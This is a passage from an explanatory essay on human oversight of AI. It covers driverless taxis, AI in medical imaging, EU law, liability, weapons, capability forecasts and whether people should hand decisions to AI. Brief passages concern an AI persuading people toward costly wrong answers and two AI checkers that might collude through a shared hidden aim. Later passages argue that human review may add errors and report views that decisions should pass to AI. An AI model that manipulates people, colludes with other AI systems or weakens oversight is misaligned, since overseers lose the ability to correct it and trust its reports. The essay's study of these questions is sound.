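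Several features of the comparison favour Waymo, though probably not by enough to reverse the result. The comparison raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so there are fewer people to hurt. But crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, which don't depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. The human average also includes drivers who were drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver would do better than that average.

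Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its mileage is almost exactly what the 3/*n* rule requires if there have been no deaths, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco struck several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. Waymo's totals include crashes that other drivers caused, so it needs many more miles to meet the same standard.

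Driverless taxis are still the clearest example of people relying on a machine without following each of its decisions. People can do this because crashes are easy to recognise, happen soon after the mistake and are frequent enough to measure.

### When every car has the same fault

A software fault can affect a whole fleet, whereas a tired driver is a danger on only one road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. On 18 May 2026, seven of them entered lanes with active construction around San Francisco, in some cases because the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Five had driven into closed construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April.

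Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. In November, after further incidents in construction zones, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then halted freeway rides across the country and issued two more recalls, one over how its cars handle closed lanes and one over how they respond to directions from police officers. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles.

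The crash statistics did not show this problem, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. The closed-lane events also caused no crashes or injuries, so they would not have appeared in an injury rate.

Bad weather caused similar trouble. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (2026) describes a recall of cars that slowed for standing water on faster roads but might not stop. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May because of extreme weather. Waymo's crash comparison covers cities with little snow, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive in snow.

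Fixes to self-driving cars also need testing. Waymo installed an update to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations came afterward, so the federal regulator is investigating whether the update failed.

People supervise driverless taxis as a fleet. They decide which roads the cars may use, investigate patterns of failure and order repairs. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways because they had driven into construction zones, not because officials lacked time to review the cars' decisions.

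### AI and radiologists in breast screening

Doctors usually still sign off on an AI's reading of a medical image. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden led by the radiologist Kristina Lång at Lund University. It enrolled more than 105,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists could see the rating and any suspicious areas the system had marked. Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported the cancers found later in *The Lancet* in 2026.

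| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. The difference between the groups in the number of cancers found between screenings could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI would not make that number much worse, and it did show this. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them.

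MASAI does not show what would happen without radiologists, because at least one had to read every mammogram. This requirement also limited how much the AI could reduce radiologists' workload, since each woman's mammogram still needed one reading.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some idea of what the remaining radiologist contributes. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) calculated how many cancers different combinations would have found: 250 for two radiologists, 246 for AI alone, 261 for one radiologist with AI, and 269 for both radiologists with AI.

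Adding one radiologist to the AI therefore found 15 more cancers, or one for about every 3,700 mammograms. At a minute per mammogram, that is about 62 hours of a radiologist's time for each extra cancer. Many health services would pay for that, but one with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours to examine women who already have symptoms. Radiologists also played a part in "AI alone", because they discussed the suspicious mammograms before calling anyone back.

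### When doctors add less

The meta-analysis of people working with AI found that they tended to do worse than AI alone when AI was better than people alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) found something similar in diagnosis. They gave 50 American doctors written descriptions of patients and scored their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

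The experiment used only six cases, and the researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, which the doctors may not have done when they used it. The doctors also started with a tidy written summary, which a real patient doesn't bring. But today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so their advantage over doctors on written cases like these has probably grown.

Radiologists make a related mistake with AI predictions. In an experiment with chest X-rays, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. They concluded that hospitals should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. MASAI comes close to this by letting AI decide which mammograms get a second reader.

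Using AI may also weaken doctors' own skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that points out growths. In examinations without AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If AI caused the fall, a doctor who mainly checks AI's work may gradually get worse at checking it.

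### An eye test without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms until sight begins to fail. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A clinic employee photographs the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

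Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 90.7% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight, a much higher error rate than in the earlier examples.

The FDA accepted an imperfect system partly because the task suits autonomy. The software answers one narrow question, a specialist sees everyone it refers, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough that the next year's test catches some missed cases. Many patients would otherwise go untested. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye specialist (Wolf et al., 2024).

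Permission did not lead to widespread use. In a study of American insurance records, Wu and colleagues (2023) counted only about 15,000 claims for AI eye screening up to June 2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The low use is probably due to the cost of cameras, uncertain payment and the work of fitting a new test into a clinic's day. A shortage of doctors to check the results can't explain it, since the test doesn't need a doctor to check them.

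### Radiologists since Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would read images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Demand for radiologists has instead grown. Mousa (2025) reports in *Works in Progress* magazine that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Lohr (2025) reports in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

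The forecast was about jobs as well as ability. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, perform procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. If AI took over all the interpretation, each radiologist could do about 1.6 times as much of their other work. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the amount of work grew by less than that, and doctors have been ordering more scans.

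The growth in radiology jobs isn't good evidence that a doctor has to check every image. Some of the demand comes from rules and payment systems that require a doctor's signature, whether or not it improves the result. Most AI imaging systems are approved only to assist a doctor, and many cover a single condition, while a radiologist must notice anything wrong in the image. A hospital that wanted to remove the doctor would often have to combine many systems and persuade an insurer to pay for readings no doctor had signed.

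### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

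- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Little of this requires a person to approve each decision. A stop button and good monitoring might be enough for some systems, though regulators and courts have yet to settle how much oversight is needed. The main exception is identifying people remotely, for example by face. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though some police and border work is exempt.

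EU lawmakers have postponed Article 14, which was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

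The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such requirements work. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, the rules can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame to the people operating it. He proposes that agencies rely on human oversight only after producing evidence that it would work. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but only a test can establish whether they catch many errors.

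### Why liability keeps a person in place

A person may also stay involved in each case because somebody has to answer for mistakes. Suppose an AI system misreads one scan in 1,000, and each misreading leads to $100,000 in compensation, or $100 per scan on average. A doctor's review costs $30 per scan and catches a tenth of the errors, so it prevents only $10 of compensation per scan, less than it costs. But if the doctor's insurer pays for the remaining errors, the hospital avoids the full $100 by spending $30.

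The insurer would eventually raise its premiums, and the doctor would charge more to cover them. The arrangement therefore makes most sense where insurers know how to price a doctor's mistakes but not a machine's. If the doctor were removed, somebody else would then have to accept a risk that is hard to price.

AI also changes the doctor's incentives. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half sided against the radiologist when AI had missed the bleed too, and about 73% did when AI had found it. A radiologist who expects such a verdict has a reason to follow AI's warnings even when they look wrong, and patients may then have unnecessary tests.

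The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road but had been looking at her phone. She had neglected her job, though people are bad at watching for rare failures. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

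Waymo owns its cars and, with no driver to blame, has to answer for their faults itself. The maker of LumineticsCore likewise accepts liability for the test's results. In both cases, the company took on the responsibility where a person no longer decides each case. Companies are also more willing to accept liability when they can measure the error rate, so liability and statistical testing tend to go together.

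### Weapons

Governments also keep people in charge of decisions for reasons unrelated to how well people decide. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026).

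On 21 November governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

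Neither account from Shenzhen makes the human role depend on people choosing targets better than machines do. A government could accept that machines make fewer mistakes and still believe that only a person should decide to kill, or fear that two automated forces would escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

People can also control a weapon without deciding on every shot. For decades, navies have used defensive guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically because a crew might react too slowly. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode.

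## When AI might surpass people generally, and whether the limits would then end

Rules that keep a person in charge of a diagnosis or a weapon date from a period, not yet over, when people are better than machines at some of the judgement involved. How long that period lasts depends on when AI surpasses people generally. Forecasts often merge that date with the date a system can first do a particular task and the date people start using it for that task.

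AI can be able to do a task years before it is widely used for it. Software could screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor in 2018, but American clinics were still hardly using it five years later. People can also use AI for a task before it can do it reliably, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did when they relied on ChatGPT for research. Chess programs surpassed the best human players decades ago but never came close to surpassing people generally.

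### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how quickly AI's abilities are growing. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours as

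1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

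A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. At the current rate, that would take nine and a half months, until early September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, until about October 2028.

These dates depend on which part of the trend we extend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in 17, 11 or 8 months. Today's horizon is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that the mix of tasks alone often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size in today's horizon would move the date by 3.6 months.

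Many of the human times are also estimates, not measurements. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the newer set are estimates too.

Multiplying a task's human completion time by a given factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of task length added nearly the same difficulty. This slightly strengthens the case for extending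 the trend from 27 hours, since models are already past the range where progress was unusually easy, but the data included hardly any tasks longer than 27 hours.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how noisy the measure is. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks in between.

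Even if a model reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) on schedule, it would fail half of the tasks of that length. If *b* were 1, it would achieve a 90% success rate only on tasks of up to about 19 hours. The tasks would also be largely software tasks that a program can mark. Horizons are good evidence of how fast AI is improving at such work, but they can't show when AI will surpass people generally, because they leave out most of the other work people do.

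### Judgement and everyday research

METR has begun to test some of that other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

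The models are improving at these tasks too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, so people may be slow to notice when AI surpasses them generally.

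Ordinary research at AI companies also looks harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The 46% success rate suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most on this work, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks.

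Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He estimates that the companies' agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He compares these time horizons with ones dozens of times longer, but METR didn't measure the longer ones. Naam took them from extrapolations that convert a model's combined score on many benchmarks into a time horizon.

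An 80% success rate is also a hard standard for everyday work, because employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do. If 15% of requests were impossible, or depended on a file the agent couldn't open, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A skilled person might miss that standard too. Naam is probably right that everyday research is much harder for AI than benchmarks, but his ratios are a poor measure of how much harder.

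### What forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panellists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100. To count as AGI, a system had to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each.

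*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups gave an 80% chance that AI will surpass people generally this century. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Combining the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by around 2057.

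The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that 2027 will probably bring an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would effectively mean surpassing people generally. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

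Anthropic asked a different question in August 2026 and published the answers in October in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

| Who | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When will AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so before 2100? | 2050 |
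| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Will AI be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown? | 35–65% chance |
| Anthropic employees | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% say yes |
| American adults | The same | 39% say yes |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. The institute's panel wouldn't count a system that a company kept for its own use, however capable, or one that cost ten times as much as a person. A Nobel-level discovery would require AI to surpass people only at a narrow range of tasks. Anthropic's employees could all be right about 2030 even if AI were still worse than a good manager at settling a dispute between colleagues.

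But wording can't explain a gap of more than 20 years between the panel and Lifland's group. The panel gave the later date even though it set the lower standard of ability, a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best in the world. The two Anthropic surveys also found that employees and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about what would follow from it.

Past accuracy is some guide to which forecasters to trust. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies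 passed that by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

The institute's panel may be making the same mistake. It also estimated when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. When the survey opened, the best model could do so on tasks of up to 1.5 hours. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in about nine months, but the median expert's estimate was 2030.

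This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not to pick a particular earlier year. Todd scored predictions about revenue and benchmarks over a year or two, and AI improves fastest at what benchmarks can measure. A forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that AI will take decades to surpass people at the last few kinds of work.

The fast forecasts have also changed a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The biggest reason for the November 2026 change was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence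 METR had found most informative, so other forecasters can't judge it for themselves.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but expect the effects to arrive only as fast as people build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work.

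Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came around 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will have to learn to use AI the same way, by trial and error.

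Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers studied it in a hospital. Developers can often find such failures only by using a system in real conditions, and safety concerns limit how fast they can do that. A technology can also be widely used but only for a small share of people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

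Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI will leave people far behind. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison is between AI and trained people who have good software, including AI. They think chess is a misleading example because few real tasks leave as much room to exceed the best human performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and people have good reason to resist bad advice.

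In their account, people keep control partly because firms want systems that work, and a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. A growing share of human work would then be specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. Human limits would still constrain deployment, by design, and AI would spread about as fast as people could manage it.

In their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project pointed out that many professionals, in medicine and elsewhere, had begun using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also argued that AI might speed up AI research, and that this would matter more than how quickly a hospital changes its procedures. An AI company can deploy its own agents on its own research without needing a licence or a customer.

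By late 2026, the case for slow adoption had held up best outside software. Doctors still sign off on most AI readings of medical images, and early in the year agents on Anthropic's developer platform did far more software engineering than any other kind of work. OpenAI's and Google's figures on everyday research are also what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The revenue figures fit less well, because customers paying $100 billion a year are doing more than experimenting, though much of that money may come from the same few fields.

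The claims about ability have held up less well. In mathematics, as in chess, it turned out to be possible to perform far better than the best people. Human mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, with all the tools they could build.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz for money while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer their answers. The quiz takers followed the model about 7.6 percentage points more often, including when it steered them towards wrong answers that cost them money. The stakes were small, and the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, so the result doesn't quite meet Narayanan and Kapoor's terms. It is still evidence against their view, since the model was already old by 2026.

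The evidence on forecasting is more mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* presents its benchmark as evidence in a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In autumn 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, where zero is perfect. Extending the trend suggested that models would match them around the end of 2026, much closer to Cowen's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't forecast much better than trained people, so matching superforecasters would not refute them. The randomness of events may well prevent AI from going much further.

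### Whether human limits slow the arrival

The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be the first field where human limits stop constraining AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A straight line through those two figures would reach 100% in early 2028, but people presumably started with the tasks that were easiest to hand over.

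Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work would take, and that Claude does its part instantly. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Speeding it up tenfold in the same way would require people to lead no more than 10% of the work. People's attention would therefore limit the pace of AI research long after AI had taken over most of it.

METR's assessment suggests that the effect is already larger than 1.35. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This estimate is compatible with the 1.35 figure because Claude also helps people with the 74% that they lead. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent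 further acceleration.

But the estimate relies heavily on a combined benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Research could therefore go twice as fast by this measure while the date when AI surpasses people generally moved much less.

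Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that agents at OpenAI also do about three days' worth of work for each day a researcher works. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, people still choose the research questions, pick out the findings worth following up, and have the final say on expanding, halting or releasing a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

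Human limits probably matter most in teaching AI the kinds of judgement that no program can grade. DeepSeek's training on mathematics used about 5.3 million automatically graded answers. If an expert needed a full day to judge each answer, as might happen with a business strategy, grading 5.3 million would take more than 20,000 working years. Developers have to find another way, such as having models do the grading, training on far fewer examples, or relying on skills that carry over from tasks a program can grade.

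Each of these may work to some extent. Claude Opus 5.5 was better than experts at choosing experiments when the results could be scored, which shows that practice can build something that looks like judgement. Its progress at designing evaluations suggests that some of this ability carries over to work without automatic scores. If much of it carries over, human limits may delay AI surpassing people generally by only a few years. If little does, AI could keep extending its lead at checkable work while its judgement improved about as fast as people could teach it.

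People could also deliberately delay the point at which AI surpasses them generally. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown because of the risks. A slowdown would be a decision rather than a cognitive limit, though one reason for it is that people need time to find out whether a new system is safe.

### Whether the limits would outlast it

A system that surpassed people generally would be better than the best people at both doing and checking work. It would also be better at working out what a client probably wants, noticing when another agent had gone wrong, and explaining a merger agreement to the people who had to sign it. Anthropic's agents wait for a person's answer for about 80% of their interactive sessions, but an agent with these abilities would seldom need to.

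Human review would then often make results worse, because a reviewer who overruled even a few right answers could easily cause more errors than she corrected.

People would still need evidence that an AI system had surpassed them generally and was reporting honestly. Track records could provide that evidence for frequent decisions with quick results, as they do for driverless taxis. They would help much less with mergers or wars, where there are few cases and the results take years to appear. A second AI system could check the first, but the two might share a blind spot or a hidden aim. People's limited ability to check would therefore still matter, but they would be judging whether to trust the system rather than whether each answer was right.

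Whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all is a separate question, and AI leaders publicly disagreed about it in November 2026. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

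Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

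Judging by these statements, the three executives agree more with each other than with the employees Axios described. None of them publicly defended letting AI govern. There is a real argument for the employees' view, however. If a system reliably made better decisions than people about, say, which patients should get scarce organs, more patients would die if a human had to decide.

The main argument on the other side is about keeping control over decisions, whether or not people make them better than AI. Patients who object to a human committee's rule for allocating organs can campaign to change it or replace the people who made it. They might reasonably want to keep that power even if an AI system's rule would save more lives, much as governments may insist on human control of weapons however accurate the machines are. Amodei's distinction helps with clear cases like driving, but it is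 harder to apply to allocating organs, which is both a task and an act of government.

People can keep authority over AI without approving every decision. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways without having to review how each car chose its lane. A health service could decide how much weight to give a patient's age and leave the matching of organs to AI. Setting the weight would take people little time, but they would still have to understand its effects. If they had to ask the system to explain the choices, and then nearly always took its advice, the system would in effect be making the decision, even though they had authority over it.
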